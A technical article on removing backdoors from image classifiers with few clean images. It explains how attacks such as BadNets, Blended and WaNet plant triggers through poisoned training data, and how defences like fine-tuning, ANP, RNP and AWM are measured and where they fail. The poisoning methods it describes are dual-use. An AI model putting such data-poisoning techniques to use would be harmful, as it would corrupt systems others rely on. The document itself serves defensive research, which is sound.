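# Removing backdoors from image classifiers with few clean images and synthesised triggers

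## How backdoors work in image classifiers and how their removal is measured

In a backdoor attack, an attacker tampers with an image classifier's training so that the model gives an answer the attacker chose whenever an image contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. The model behaves normally on other images, which keeps the backdoor hidden. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) dates the first demonstrations on deep neural networks to 2017. Defences soon followed. One family tries to remove any backdoor from an already trained model, usually with only a few trustworthy images.

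In the best-known example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tampered with the training data of a US road-sign recogniser so that it would read a stop sign with a yellow square near the bottom as a speed-limit sign. It did so for 90.3% of the stop signs that carried the square. On clean signs, its accuracy averaged 89.3%, against 90.0% for a model trained on untampered data. When the researchers stuck a Post-it note on a real stop sign and photographed it, the model labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The system first located signs in a street scene and then classified each as stop, speed limit or warning, but only the classification step is relevant here.

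### How training plants the backdoor

A classifier is a function $f(x,\theta)$ that takes an image $x$, a grid of pixel values, and returns a probability for each class. The class with the highest probability is the model's prediction. The parameters $\theta$ are the numbers, often millions of them, that determine the probabilities the function returns for each image.

Training searches for parameters that make a loss small. Image classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives to the labelled class. For a picture labelled "stop", the loss is about 0.1 if the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.9, and about 4.6 if the probability is 0.01. The training algorithm computes the gradient, which is how the total loss would change with each parameter, then adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers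 the loss, and repeats.

Most classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks, whose basic part is the filter, a small array of weights (5 × 5 pixels in one of Gu and colleagues' networks). The network slides the filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the weights by the values underneath and adds up the products. The result is a map of where the image contains what the filter responds to, perhaps an edge or a patch of yellow. Later layers apply their own filters to these maps, so they respond to larger and more complex shapes.

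Now suppose an attacker copies some of the stop-sign images, pastes a yellow square on each copy and labels the copies "speed limit". Write $D_c$ for the clean images with their true labels, $D_b$ for the doctored copies and $t$ for the target class, here "speed limit". Training on the mixture means solving

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D_c} \mathcal{L}(f(x,\theta),y) \;+\; \sum_{\hat{x}\in D_b} \mathcal{L}(f(\hat{x},\theta),t).$$

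The first sum is small only if the model classifies a stop sign as "stop", and the second only if it classifies the same sign with a yellow square on it as "speed limit". The two images differ only in the square, so parameters that make both sums small must make the model's output depend on the square.

An attacker could get the same behaviour by adding a second network that detects yellow squares and overrides the first. But the customer usually fixes the architecture, so the attacker has to fit the square-detector into the existing weights, which ordinary training can do. In a simpler experiment with handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues found filters in the first layer that responded only to the trigger. They found no such filters in their road-sign models, but they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that fired only when the trigger was present.

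That finding is the basis for the idea that a defender might remove a backdoor by pruning, which means setting selected filters or neurons to zero. The separation is often less clear than it looked in 2017. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), a survey and benchmark of removal methods, points to later measurements in which most filters reacted to the trigger at least a little and did not fall into two distinct groups.

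A customer who tests the delivered model on held-out images will probably notice nothing, because none of those images has a yellow square. In the road-sign case, the one faint clue was that accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 82.9%, though the average over the three classes mostly hid this drop.

In a clean-label attack, the attacker leaves the labels alone and adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class, so checking the labels reveals no mistakes. In an all-to-all attack, the trigger makes the classifier assign each image to the class after its true one. Most work on removal, however, deals with attacks in which a single trigger makes the classifier assign every image to one target class.

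### What the attacker controls

Researchers consider two kinds of attacker. A data-poisoning attacker can alter only the training images and labels, which the victim downloads and uses to train the model. The other kind is a cloud service or model supplier that trains the model for the victim and so controls the whole training process. This attacker can also choose the loss and the training schedule, and in some threat models can edit the parameters directly.

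Nguyen and Tran (2021) used this extra control in *WaNet*, where the trigger is a slight warping of the image. They found that with plain poisoning, the model learned stray pixel-level artefacts of the warping, and an existing defence easily detected it. They therefore added a third kind of training example, randomly warped images with correct labels, which forced the model to react to one particular warp and ignore the rest.

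The distinction between the two attackers is less clear in practice than in the surveys. Dunnett and colleagues' survey classifies BadNets as data poisoning, and the attack does work by poisoning data. But Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker with full control of training, and in some digit experiments they had to adjust the training settings for the attack to succeed.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Backdoor Learning* that an attack built for a weaker position also works from a stronger one, and that a defence built for a harder situation also works in an easier one. A method that needs only the finished model and a few clean images can therefore be used against both the weaker and the stronger attacker.

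### Kinds of trigger

Triggers, of which a yellow square is one of the simplest, differ in coverage, consistency and how they change the pixels. A local trigger covers a small part of the image, while a global one covers most of it. The attacker may use the same pattern every time or compute a new one from each image. A replacing trigger overwrites some of the pixels, an adding trigger turns an image $x$ into $\hat{x} = x + \rho$ for some pattern $\rho$, and a warping trigger only moves existing content around.

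Six attacks recur in the experiments on removal. The sorting below mostly follows the survey by Dunnett and colleagues.

| Attack | What it does to an image | Coverage | Same or image-dependent | Change to pixels | Attacker controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Pastes a small patch, such as a 3 × 3 white square, in a fixed place | Local | Same | Replaces | Data |
| Blended | Mixes in a faint second picture, such as Hello Kitty | Global | Same | Adds | Data |
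| Low-frequency (LF) | Lays a smooth pattern without fine detail over the image | Global | Same | Adds | Data |
| BPP | Rounds pixel values to fewer levels | Global | Image-dependent | Adds (disputed) | All of training |
| Input-aware (IAB) | Generates a separate patch-like pattern for each image | Mostly local | Image-dependent | Replaces (disputed) | All of training |
| WaNet | Bends the image slightly along a fixed warping field | Global | Same bend, different pixel changes | Warps | All of training |

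The disputed entries come from *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a software toolkit and benchmark used in much of this research. *BackdoorBench* classifies BPP as non-additive, and IAB and BadNets as additive. Some of the dispute is only about how "additive" is defined. Any change to an image can be written as an addition if the added pattern may depend on the image, so the label is useful to a defender only when the pattern is the same each time. By that standard, BPP is hardly additive, and "replaces" describes BadNets better than "adds".

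WaNet falls between the categories in the consistency column for a related reason. The attacker applies the same warping field to every image, but its effect on each pixel depends on the neighbouring pixels. The warping is also hard to see. When Nguyen and Tran asked people to tell doctored images from clean ones, WaNet fooled them 28% of the time, while none of the four older attacks in the test exceeded 8%.

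Blended is cruder and needs very few poisoned images. Chen, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), where they reached a success rate above 97% with 115 poisoned images, using random noise as the second picture.

In the survey's benchmark, most methods removed backdoors with newer, image-dependent triggers more easily than those with older triggers, and Blended was one of the two hardest attacks to remove of the eight tested. The distinction between trigger types still matters for trigger synthesis, the recovery of a candidate trigger from the suspect model, because searching for a trigger requires assuming something about its form.

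### Removal, detection and filtering

The term "backdoor defence" covers several different tasks. Filtering tries to remove poisoned images from a training set, which helps someone who is about to train a model but not someone who has only received a trained one. Detection tests whether a trained model has a backdoor. Removal turns a trained model into another that should be safe to use. Other defences screen each incoming image once the model is in service. Some methods do more than one of these tasks, but success at one does not imply success at another. For example, correctly detecting a backdoor in the road-sign model does not stop the model from misreading stop signs.

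Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2024), who also wrote the survey, set three goals for a repaired model in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks through Gradient-Based Model Pruning*. The trigger should no longer lead to the target class, triggered images should be assigned to their true classes, and clean images should still be classified correctly. Each goal has its own measure.

### ACC, ASR and RA

Clean accuracy (ACC) is the share of clean test images that the model classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it assigns to the target class. Testers leave out images that truly belong to the target class, because assigning them to it is correct. Recovery accuracy (RA) is the share of triggered test images that the model assigns to their true class. Wu and colleagues call RA robust accuracy.

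The model gives one answer per image, so ASR and RA cannot add up to more than 100%, but they can add up to much less. For example, a model might be tested on 1,000 photographs of stop signs with the yellow square. Before the repair, it calls 950 of them "speed limit", 40 "stop" and 10 "warning", so ASR is 95% and RA is 4%. After the repair, it calls 30 of them "speed limit", 560 "stop" and 410 "warning", so ASR is 3% and RA is 56%. The repair broke the link between the square and "speed limit" but did not teach the model to recognise the stop sign reliably. Someone who looked only at ASR would conclude that the backdoor was gone and miss the 410 signs labelled "warning", at which a car acting on that label would still not stop.

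Published results show the same pattern. In their pruning paper, Dunnett and colleagues tested several methods against the Blended attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, giving the defender 100 clean images per class. Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), an established method that uses only clean images, cut ASR from 99.71% to 3.59%. Its RA was 60.05%, so about 36% of the triggered images were assigned to a class that was neither the correct one nor the attacker's target. Their own method, which also receives a triggered copy of every clean image, reached almost the same ASR, 3.33%, but its RA was 72.03%, 12 points higher than ANP's. All figures are averages over five runs on one network architecture.

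The backdoor may not account for all of that missing 36%. ANP left the model with an ACC of 86.62%, so it also misclassified about 13% of clean images. The trigger itself can also make an image harder to classify. When Gu and colleagues tested their network without a backdoor on signs with triggers, its accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0%. Even a perfect repair should therefore leave RA somewhat below ACC. The useful comparison would be with a clean model's accuracy on the same triggered images, which papers on removal seldom report.

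ACC also has to be measured, because a defence can lower ASR by damaging the classifier. A model that labels every image "warning" has an ASR of zero. In the same experiments, the fine-tuning method FT-SAM reduced the ASR of Blended to 3.27% with only two clean images per class, but ACC fell from 93.61% to 40.03%.

Composite scores can hide the problem again. BackdoorBench includes a "defence effectiveness rate", which adds the fall in ASR to 1, subtracts the fall in ACC and halves the result. On the Blended figures above, ANP scores 0.95 and the gradient-based method 0.96. Wu and colleagues also define a version that replaces the fall in ASR with the rise in RA, which gives 0.76 and 0.83. This second score is a much better guide to whether the model again recognises stop signs carrying the trigger as stop signs.

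The size of the gap depends on the dataset as well as the method. Across the benchmark, Wu and colleagues found that the sum of ASR and RA fell further short of 100% as the number of classes rose from 10 to 43, 100 and 200. The difficulty of the datasets must explain part of this, since models do much worse on the 100-class and 200-class datasets even without an attack. It cannot explain all of it, because the 43-class dataset, German traffic signs, showed a larger gap than CIFAR-10 even though it is easier for a model trained without an attack.

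Even so, researchers were slow to adopt RA. Dunnett and colleagues survey 18 removal methods, only one of which was originally tested for whether triggered images returned to their true classes. The original claims of success for the other 17 rest on ASR and ACC.

Computing ASR or RA requires images that carry the attacker's real trigger. Unlike these researchers, a defender in practice normally has none, and so can only estimate ACC on whatever clean images are available.

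## Why the defender is assumed to hold only a few clean, correctly labelled images

A defender who receives a trained classifier needs images to repair it and to check that it still works. Most removal methods assume the defender has a small set of trigger-free, correctly labelled images, called the clean set. This assumption reflects how people acquire models they did not train.

Many people download trained classifiers. In their survey, Dunnett and colleagues cite an industry poll in which 48.1% of participants used model weights from third parties. Someone who downloads a road-sign classifier gets its parameters, but usually not the photographs it was trained on. The photographs may be private, or the publisher may have lost them. Even if they are available, they are suspect, because an attacker may have planted the backdoor by poisoning them.

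Other developers adapt a downloaded model to a new task, which is called transfer learning. In the pruning paper, Dunnett and colleagues name this as one of the main opportunities for an attacker. Developers often use transfer learning because they have few labelled images of their own, and those images can serve as the clean set.

The assumption fits outsourced training less well. A customer who sends images to a cloud service for training still has the images but lacks computing power, which Pang, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data*, give as the reason companies outsource. A small clean set is realistic here only if the service also supplied the data, or if the customer gathered the images from places an attacker could have reached.

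A defender can also collect new images. Photographing twenty stop signs is easy, but a full training set takes tens of thousands of pictures, and someone has to label each one. With that much trusted data and enough computing power, the defender could discard the suspect model and train a new one from scratch. Removal is therefore mainly useful to people who have some trusted images but too few to start again. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (Xiang, Miller and Kesidis, 2022) assumes the same limit for detection, where the defender has a small, independently collected clean set and cannot train a clean classifier for comparison.

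Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defence papers from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. Most of the defences start from a finished model: nearly 60% act after training and 33% during it. The reviewers call access to a clean holdout set "a standard assumption in the literature" and adopt it themselves, to measure clean accuracy and to have a reference for spotting anomalies. Many methods make the stronger assumption that the defender has clean images from the model's own training set, which the reviewers consider unrealistic for models that thousands of strangers download. They prefer to assume that the defender has images that resemble the training data but are not part of it.

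### What each condition contributes

The simplest repair is to continue training the suspect model on the clean set $D_m$:

$$\min_\theta \sum_{(x,y)\in D_m} \mathcal{L}(f(x,\theta),y).$$

Suppose one of the images in $D_m$ is a stop sign with a yellow square on it, labelled "speed limit". The sum then contains a term $\mathcal{L}(f(\hat{x},\theta),t)$, the same kind of term the attacker added to the training loss to plant the backdoor, so the repair would strengthen the link between the yellow square and the "speed limit" label.

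A single triggered image makes up a large share of a small set. With two samples per class (2 SPC) on CIFAR-10, the defender has 20 images, of which Dunnett and colleagues use ten for training. If one of those ten contained the trigger, triggered images would make up 10% of the training set, the same proportion they used to plant the backdoors in their experiments.

Correct labels matter because training moves the model towards predicting the given label, even if it is wrong. With only one training image per class, one wrong label leaves a class with no correct example. Methods that add a triggered copy of each clean image repeat the error, because the copy takes the original's label.

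A triggered image does harm when it carries the attacker's target label. If the trigger is a yellow square and the target label is "speed limit", a stop sign with the square and the label "stop" is not clean, but training on it teaches the model to ignore the square. Some repair methods make such images on purpose. Correct labels therefore protect against part of the contamination, but not against images from a clean-label attack, such as a speed-limit sign with the square, correctly labelled "speed limit".

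Using clean, correctly labelled images helps the repair, but having only a few of them does not. Researchers limit the number in their experiments so that the results will apply to real defenders, and they disagree about what number is realistic.

### How many images count as few

Papers usually state the defender's budget of clean images as a share of the original training set, often 1% or 10%. Pang and colleagues say earlier removal methods need 1% to 5%, which they call unrealistic because end users often have no training data. Dunnett and colleagues add that percentages are hard to compare between datasets of different sizes, and that 1% of a large dataset may be more than any defender can get, so they count samples per class and test 2, 10 and 100.

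This table shows the difference in numbers. The per-class figures are averages because some datasets have more images of some classes than others.

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | 1% of them | 1%, per class | 2 SPC | 100 SPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 20 | 1,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 50,000 | 500 | 5 | 200 | 10,000 |
| German traffic signs | 43 | about 39,200 | about 390 | about 9 | 86 | 4,300 |
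| ImageNet-1K | 1,000 | about 1.28 million | about 12,800 | about 13 | 2,000 | 100,000 |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are the same size, so 1% is 500 images in both, but that gives 50 images per class in CIFAR-10 and only five in CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-1K, 1% means labelling about 25 times as many images as on CIFAR-10, but gives about a quarter as many per class. If the difficulty of a repair depends mainly on how many examples of each class the model sees, the number of images per class is a better measure than the percentage.

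With a budget set in samples per class (SPC), the total work grows with the number of classes. A budget of 100 SPC is 1,000 images on CIFAR-10 but 100,000 on ImageNet-1K, which is no longer a small set. Dunnett and colleagues tested datasets with 10 and 43 classes, where the problem is mild. Most other defences have also been tested on datasets with few classes. Abad and colleagues found that over 73% were evaluated on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and only about 20% on ImageNet-1K. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, 1% of the training set is 500 or 600 images, which may be why setting the budget as a percentage seemed harmless.

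A budget of 2 SPC, or 0.04% of CIFAR-10's training set, is far below the convention. Detection has worked with budgets nearly as small. Xiang and colleagues normally used 20 clean images per class, which they describe as similar to most earlier methods of the same type. In one experiment they used three per class on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, another ten-class set, and one per class on CIFAR-100. Their test still separated all nine backdoored models from the three clean ones. But detection is an easier task, because it only gives a yes or no for each class and does not change the model.

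A repair can damage the model, so the defender also needs images to measure the damage, and these should be separate from the training images. For methods that need validation, Dunnett and colleagues set aside 10% of the clean set, except at two samples per class (SPC), where they use one image of each class for training and the other for validation. On CIFAR-10, this gives ten validation images at both 2 and 10 SPC.

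With ten images, measured accuracy can only move in steps of 10 percentage points. If the true accuracy is $p$ and the defender tests $n$ randomly chosen images, the standard error of the measurement is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

For a model with a true accuracy of 90%, the standard error of measured accuracy is about 9.5 percentage points with ten images and 1.3 with 500. Ten images would probably reveal a collapse like FT-SAM's fall to 40% in the Blended experiment, but a fall from 93% to 87% would be too small to detect. Dunnett and colleagues' own method stops pruning when validation accuracy drops below a chosen threshold, so with small budgets it relies on a very rough accuracy estimate to decide when to stop.

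### Weaker and stronger versions of the assumption

Pang and colleagues avoided the need for labels by training a second network to copy the suspect model's outputs on 2,500 unlabelled clean images. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks fell from 97.18% to 3.74%, while clean accuracy (ACC) fell only from 92.74% to 91.59%. They still used 250 images per class, and the smallest number they tried was 500 in total. Avoiding labels would hardly matter at 2 SPC, since anyone can label 20 road signs in a minute. It is more useful where images are plentiful and labelling takes an expert, as with medical scans.

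Clean images matter more when there are no human labels. If the suspect model labels the stop sign with the yellow square, it outputs "speed limit", and the second network learns the backdoor from that label. A person would label the same image "stop", and a network repaired with that label would learn the correct answer.

Pang and colleagues also tried repairing the CIFAR-10 models with images from other sources. They built a more varied version of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of scaled-down ImageNet photographs, using images from 1,000 classes.

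| Unlabelled images used | Average ASR | Average ACC | Attack that survived best |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.74% | 91.59% | WaNet, 9.86% |
| German traffic signs | 17.99% | 82.59% | WaNet, 83.89% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 15.32% | 91.06% | Blended, 61.75% |
| Varied Tiny-ImageNet | 9.71% | 91.99% | WaNet, 22.60% |

The last column is a better guide for a defender than the averages, which look tolerable, because the defender does not know which attack was used on the model. With traffic signs, the method worked well against most attacks but hardly at all against WaNet. With ordinary Tiny-ImageNet, Blended survived. Variety seems to help, since ASR tended to fall when the researchers spread a fixed total of 2,000 images over more classes.

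This also matters for Abad and colleagues' proposal. Researchers normally take the clean set from the benchmark itself, so it matches the training data very closely. Pang and colleagues, for example, split the official test images into one part for defence and one for testing. A defender who photographs local road signs with a phone will have images that match less closely, probably somewhere between the first row of the table and the others.

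Other methods need even less data. Abad and colleagues review a "one-shot" removal method and another that recovers a trigger from a single image. CLP, which Dunnett and colleagues compared with their own method, prunes without any data. But a defender with no images cannot measure ACC, and so cannot tell whether a repair has ruined the classifier.

*Beyond Small Patches* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) avoids this problem by leaving the model unchanged. Its system, TRIM, divides each incoming image into regions, covers the smaller ones in turn, and permanently repaints any that change the prediction when covered. It needs no clean images and no access to the model's parameters. The lowest attack success rate with TRIM was 1.16%, and the highest accuracy was 87.87%. The backdoor stays in the model, though, so TRIM has to process every image for as long as the model is in use. TRIM also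 uses other pre-trained networks to divide and repaint the images, so it relies on other people's training data instead of the defender's.

### Making clean images from the model itself

A defender who has the model but no images can try to produce some by model inversion. In ordinary training the images are fixed and the parameters change. Model inversion fixes the parameters and changes the pixels. It starts from an arbitrary image, often random noise, and uses gradients to solve

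$$\min_x \; -\log f_c(x,\theta) + \lambda R(x),$$

where $f_c(x,\theta)$ is the probability the model gives to class $c$. The term $R(x)$ penalises images that do not look like photographs, for example those with abrupt jumps between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The result is an image that the model confidently assigns to class $c$. It comes with a label, because the defender chose $c$, and the defender can repeat the process from different starting points to get as many images as needed. According to Xiang and colleagues, DeepInspect, a detection method that Chen and colleagues published in 2019, constructs its clean images by model inversion.

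Using a backdoored model to generate clean images risks reproducing the trigger. In the road-sign example, a yellow square easily raises the probability of "speed limit", so a search for a typical speed-limit sign may put one in the picture. The defender would then mistake a triggered image with the target label for a clean one. Images made for the other classes should be safer, since the square lowers their probability.

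Trigger synthesis uses almost the same search as model inversion, but starts from real images and penalises large changes to them. Inverted images may therefore contain a trigger, so they are probably safer to use for detection than for fine-tuning, where a trigger would do damage.

### How a defender could know that the images are clean

The defender does not know what the trigger looks like, so cannot simply search the images for it. Usually the best assurance that images are clean is knowing where they came from. Someone who poisoned a training set two years ago is unlikely to have put yellow squares on the signs that the defender photographs today. Xiang and colleagues have the defender collect images independently because the training set is unavailable, but doing so also provides this assurance.

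Drawing a sample from the suspect training set is much riskier. If a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training images carry the trigger, a random sample of $n$ images is entirely clean with probability about $(1-\epsilon)^n$. Abad and colleagues found that 1% and 5% were the most common poisoning rates in the literature. At 1%, a sample of 20 images is entirely clean 82% of the time, and a sample of 500 is entirely clean less than 1% of the time. At the 10% rate in Dunnett and colleagues' experiments, a sample of 20 is entirely clean only 12% of the time.

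With 20 images, the defender can at least look closely at each one. This would catch a yellow square trigger, but it is less reliable against WaNet's barely visible warping.

There are also automatic methods for selecting a clean subset from poisoned training data, such as Meta-Sift (Zeng et al., 2023). In Abad and colleagues' tests on ImageNet-1K, it was the only defence to combine an ASR of at most about 1% with a usable ACC, roughly 66% to 80%. On CIFAR-100, ACC was only 9% to 13%, and ASR rose to 68% at the highest poisoning rate. Abad and colleagues used default settings, which may have put some methods at a disadvantage. They also measured the resulting models, not the purity of the selected images, so it is unclear from these results how many triggered images got through. Meta-Sift also needs the training data, which someone who has only downloaded a model does not have.

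Images that no attacker has touched may still resemble triggered ones. Pang and colleagues found that ASR rose for Blended, WaNet and SIG (which lays faint stripes over the image) as they used more images from the two versions of Tiny-ImageNet. They suggest that some web photographs contain light noise similar to these triggers. This is plausible, but they did not test it by removing noisy images or adding triggered ones. With more images, the second network may instead have become a better copy of the suspect model, including its backdoor.

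One comparison by Pang and colleagues gives an idea of how wrong labels affect the repair, though they did not set out to study this. They trained the second network on only the suspect model's top answer for each image, instead of its full set of probabilities. The suspect models had an average accuracy of about 93%, so roughly 7% of these answers must have been wrong. The repair still worked, with an average ASR of 2.77% and an ACC of 90.50%, about one percentage point lower than with full probabilities.

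A few per cent of wrong labels among 2,500 images therefore seem to do little harm, at least when the model itself made the mistakes, which may differ from a careless human's. At 2 SPC on CIFAR-10, the same error rate would mean one or two wrong labels among 20 images, and each could remove a class's only training example or its only validation image.

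## Removing a backdoor with clean images alone

The oldest way to repair a backdoored classifier is fine-tuning, the further training on the clean set described above. Most later methods that use only clean images either change how the fine-tuning works or prune part of the network. They look for a difference between the parts of the network that detect the trigger and the parts that classify ordinary images. With one partial exception, they don't try to find out what the trigger looks like.

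### Fine-tuning, FT-SAM and attention distillation

Fine-tuning on clean images does little to change the backdoored road-sign model. The model already labels clean stop signs correctly, so its loss on them is small, and so are the gradients. A filter that responds only to the yellow square may not be corrected at all. Networks of this kind usually pass on a filter's positive outputs and replace negative ones with zero. If the result is zero for every clean image, a slight change to the filter's weights doesn't affect the loss. The gradient for those weights is then zero, so training leaves them almost unchanged.

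How well fine-tuning works depends heavily on the attack. Pang and colleagues fine-tuned backdoored models on 2,500 labelled images for 100 passes through the set. On German traffic signs, the attack success rate (ASR) of WaNet fell from 93.58% to 0.61%, but that of BadNets fell only from 100% to 99.99%. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning cut the ASR of BadNets to 9.70% but barely lowered that of LC, a clean-label attack.

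FT-SAM, from 2023, is an attempt to make fine-tuning move the model further. Its developers, as Dunnett and colleagues report in their survey, noticed that ordinary fine-tuning hardly changed the size of the weights. They suspected that the model was stuck in a local minimum, a point in parameter space from which every small step raises the loss. FT-SAM therefore looks for the small change $\xi$ to the parameters that would do most damage on the clean set $D_m$, and trains the model to classify well even after that change:

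$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|T_\theta^{-1}\xi\|_2 \le \epsilon} \; \mathcal{L}(D_m, \theta+\xi).$$

Here $T_\theta$ is a diagonal matrix of the parameters' absolute values, which lets large weights change more than small ones. The developers wanted this because they found that neurons with large weights tended to react more strongly to the trigger.

The bound $\epsilon$ limits the trial change at each step, but not how far the parameters drift over many steps. With plenty of images, the clean loss limits this drift. With only two images per class, the model can fit every training image and still lose most of what it had learned, which probably explains why FT-SAM's clean accuracy (ACC) fell to 40% in the Blended experiment described earlier.

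Neural attention distillation (NAD), from 2021, uses two copies of the suspect model. The defender fine-tunes the first copy, called the teacher, and then trains the second, the student, to classify the clean images while its internal responses stay close to the teacher's. For each layer $l$, NAD combines the outputs $f_{l,i}$ of all the filters into one map,

$$A(x,\theta,l)=\sum_i |f_{l,i}(x,\theta)|^p, \qquad p>1,$$

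which records where in the image the layer responds most. The student's loss is the usual cross-entropy plus a penalty for the distance between the two models' maps, after scaling each map to length one.

A teacher fine-tuned on clean images may still have the backdoor, in which case NAD may not remove it from the student. This fits Pang and colleagues' traffic-sign results for the striped SIG trigger, which worked 96.59% of the time after fine-tuning and 96.64% after NAD. But on the same dataset, NAD reduced the BadNets trigger's success rate to 9.22%, although fine-tuning alone had failed completely. The student can evidently retain less of the backdoor than a fine-tuned model, though it isn't clear when.

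### Pruning suspicious filters

Fine-Pruning, from 2018, targets filters that fine-tuning can't change. Like Gu and colleagues, the paper found a small group of filters in the last convolutional layer that only triggered images activated. A defender has no triggered images, but can measure which filters are least active on clean ones. Fine-Pruning removes filters one at a time, starting with the lowest average activation, until accuracy on validation images falls below a chosen limit. It then fine-tunes the model to recover some of the lost accuracy.

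Fine-Pruning works if the backdoor occupies filters in the last layer that are barely active on clean images, but more complex triggers activate filters throughout the network. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) tested Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10 against 12 attacks, using 500 clean images. The average attack success rate fell only from 96.34% to 56.45%, and accuracy on clean images dropped by almost eight points.

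Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), which Wu and Wang published in 2021, targets sensitive neurons rather than inactive ones. Suppose a filter detects yellow squares and pushes the classifier towards "speed limit". Amplifying the filter, or shifting its output upwards, may make it respond to clean stop signs as well. Wu and Wang found that when they chose small changes to the neurons to cause as many errors as possible, backdoored models made more errors than clean ones, and most of those errors were predictions of the target class.

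ANP turns this into a search for a mask $m$, with one value between 0 and 1 for each of the $n$ neurons:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n} \Big[\alpha\,\mathcal{L}\big(D_m;\, m\circ w,\, b\big) + \beta \max_{\delta,\xi\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} \mathcal{L}\big(D_m;\, (m+\delta)\circ w,\, (1+\xi)\circ b\big)\Big].$$

The symbol $\circ$ means multiplying all of a neuron's weights $w$, or its bias $b$ (the constant it adds to its output), by a single number. The first term keeps the masked model accurate on clean images. The second term is the loss after the most damaging change allowed. For example, $\epsilon=0.4$ lets each neuron's weights change by up to 40% of their original size. The algorithm alternates between finding the damaging changes $\delta$ and $\xi$ and adjusting the mask. It then prunes the neurons with the lowest mask values.

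Li and colleagues proposed reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP), in which the defender first damages the model by raising its loss on the clean images until accuracy falls to chance, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Neurons that respond only to the trigger change little, for the same reason that fine-tuning barely changes them. The model can then no longer recognise road signs but still has its backdoor, and Li and colleagues report that it tends to assign every clean image to the target class.

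The defender then freezes these damaged parameters $\hat\theta$ and learns a mask with one value per filter:

$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^n} \; \mathcal{L}(D_m;\, m\odot\hat\theta).$$

The mask can turn a filter down but can't change what it responds to. Turning down a filter that pushes every image towards "speed limit" helps the model recover, so such filters end up with mask values near zero. The last step goes back to the original model and prunes as many filters with low mask values as it can without losing too much clean accuracy. When Li and colleagues skipped the damage step, ASR didn't fall. When they applied damage and recovery both to neurons, or both to filters, the backdoor features hardly changed.

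With 500 clean images, RNP lowered the average ASR over the 12 attacks to 5.03% and ACC from 93.54% to 92.18%. ANP's averages were 14.25% ASR and 90.64% ACC. Most of the ASR difference came from a few attacks, above all FC, which makes triggered and clean images look alike inside the network. FC's ASR was 74.75% after ANP and 1.80% after RNP. Against BadNets, RNP pruned 41 neurons and ANP pruned 94, and both methods brought ASR below 1%.

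Li and colleagues also report that RNP does badly when the attacker poisons 1% of the training data or less, because the backdoor is then harder to separate from normal features. On EfficientNet, a compact architecture, they find that RNP lowers accuracy too much unless the model is fine-tuned afterwards.

### What happens as images run out

Fine-tuning adjusts millions of weights, and 20 images are far too few to determine them. The optimiser can therefore reach many settings that classify all 20 correctly but do badly on other images. Pruning is safer in this respect because it only selects which of a few thousand filters to remove and leaves the weights of the rest unchanged.

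But pruning depends on measurements that also become unreliable with few images. Fine-Pruning ranks filters by their average activation, and the standard error of an average over $n$ images is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it is five times as large with 20 images as with 500. A filter that recognises snow-covered signs will look dormant if none of the 20 photographs was taken in winter. BNP, a pruning method from 2022, compares the mean and spread of each filter's output on clean images with values stored during training, when triggered images were also present. In a small sample, the mean and spread can differ from the stored values by chance.

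ANP fails more visibly. In *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, Chai and Chen (2022) examined how the most damaging changes affected a model with a BadNets backdoor. With enough clean images, the changed model mostly predicted the target class. With ten images, its predictions were spread evenly over the classes, so the changes no longer helped locate the backdoor. After pruning, ASR was still 32.83% and ACC had fallen from 87.83% to 60.35%.

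More clean images would fix the overfitting and the noisy averages, but they still wouldn't show what the trigger does. A backdoored model and a clean one can have the same loss on any number of clean images. Each pruning method therefore relies on a guess about backdoors, for example that their neurons are quiet or sensitive, and more clean images don't correct a wrong guess. RNP did worse with more data in some of Li and colleagues' tests. For two attacks whose triggers cover the whole image, ACC fell from nearly 90% to below 30% as the clean set grew to 5,000 images. The researchers suspect that RNP had begun to prune neurons that the model needed for clean images.

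### Methods for very small or unlabelled clean sets

Chai and Chen's answer to ANP's failure was adversarial weight masking (AWM). It makes two main changes. The mask now has a value for each weight instead of each neuron, and AWM leaves these values as fractions, so it can weaken a connection without cutting it. The second change moves the damage from the network to the image. AWM looks for a single pattern $\Delta$ that causes the most errors when added to every clean image, and masks the weights that react to it:

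$$\min_{m\in[0,1]^d} \Big[\alpha\mathcal{L}(x;\,m\odot\theta) + \beta\max_{\|\Delta\|_1\le\tau}\mathcal{L}(x+\Delta;\,m\odot\theta) + \gamma\|m\|_1\Big].$$

The bound $\tau$ limits the total size of the pattern, and the last term pushes mask values towards zero. The pattern makes AWM the partial exception among these methods, though AWM doesn't look for a particular target class or check that $\Delta$ resembles a real trigger. AWM belongs to a wider family of methods that train against worst-case input changes.

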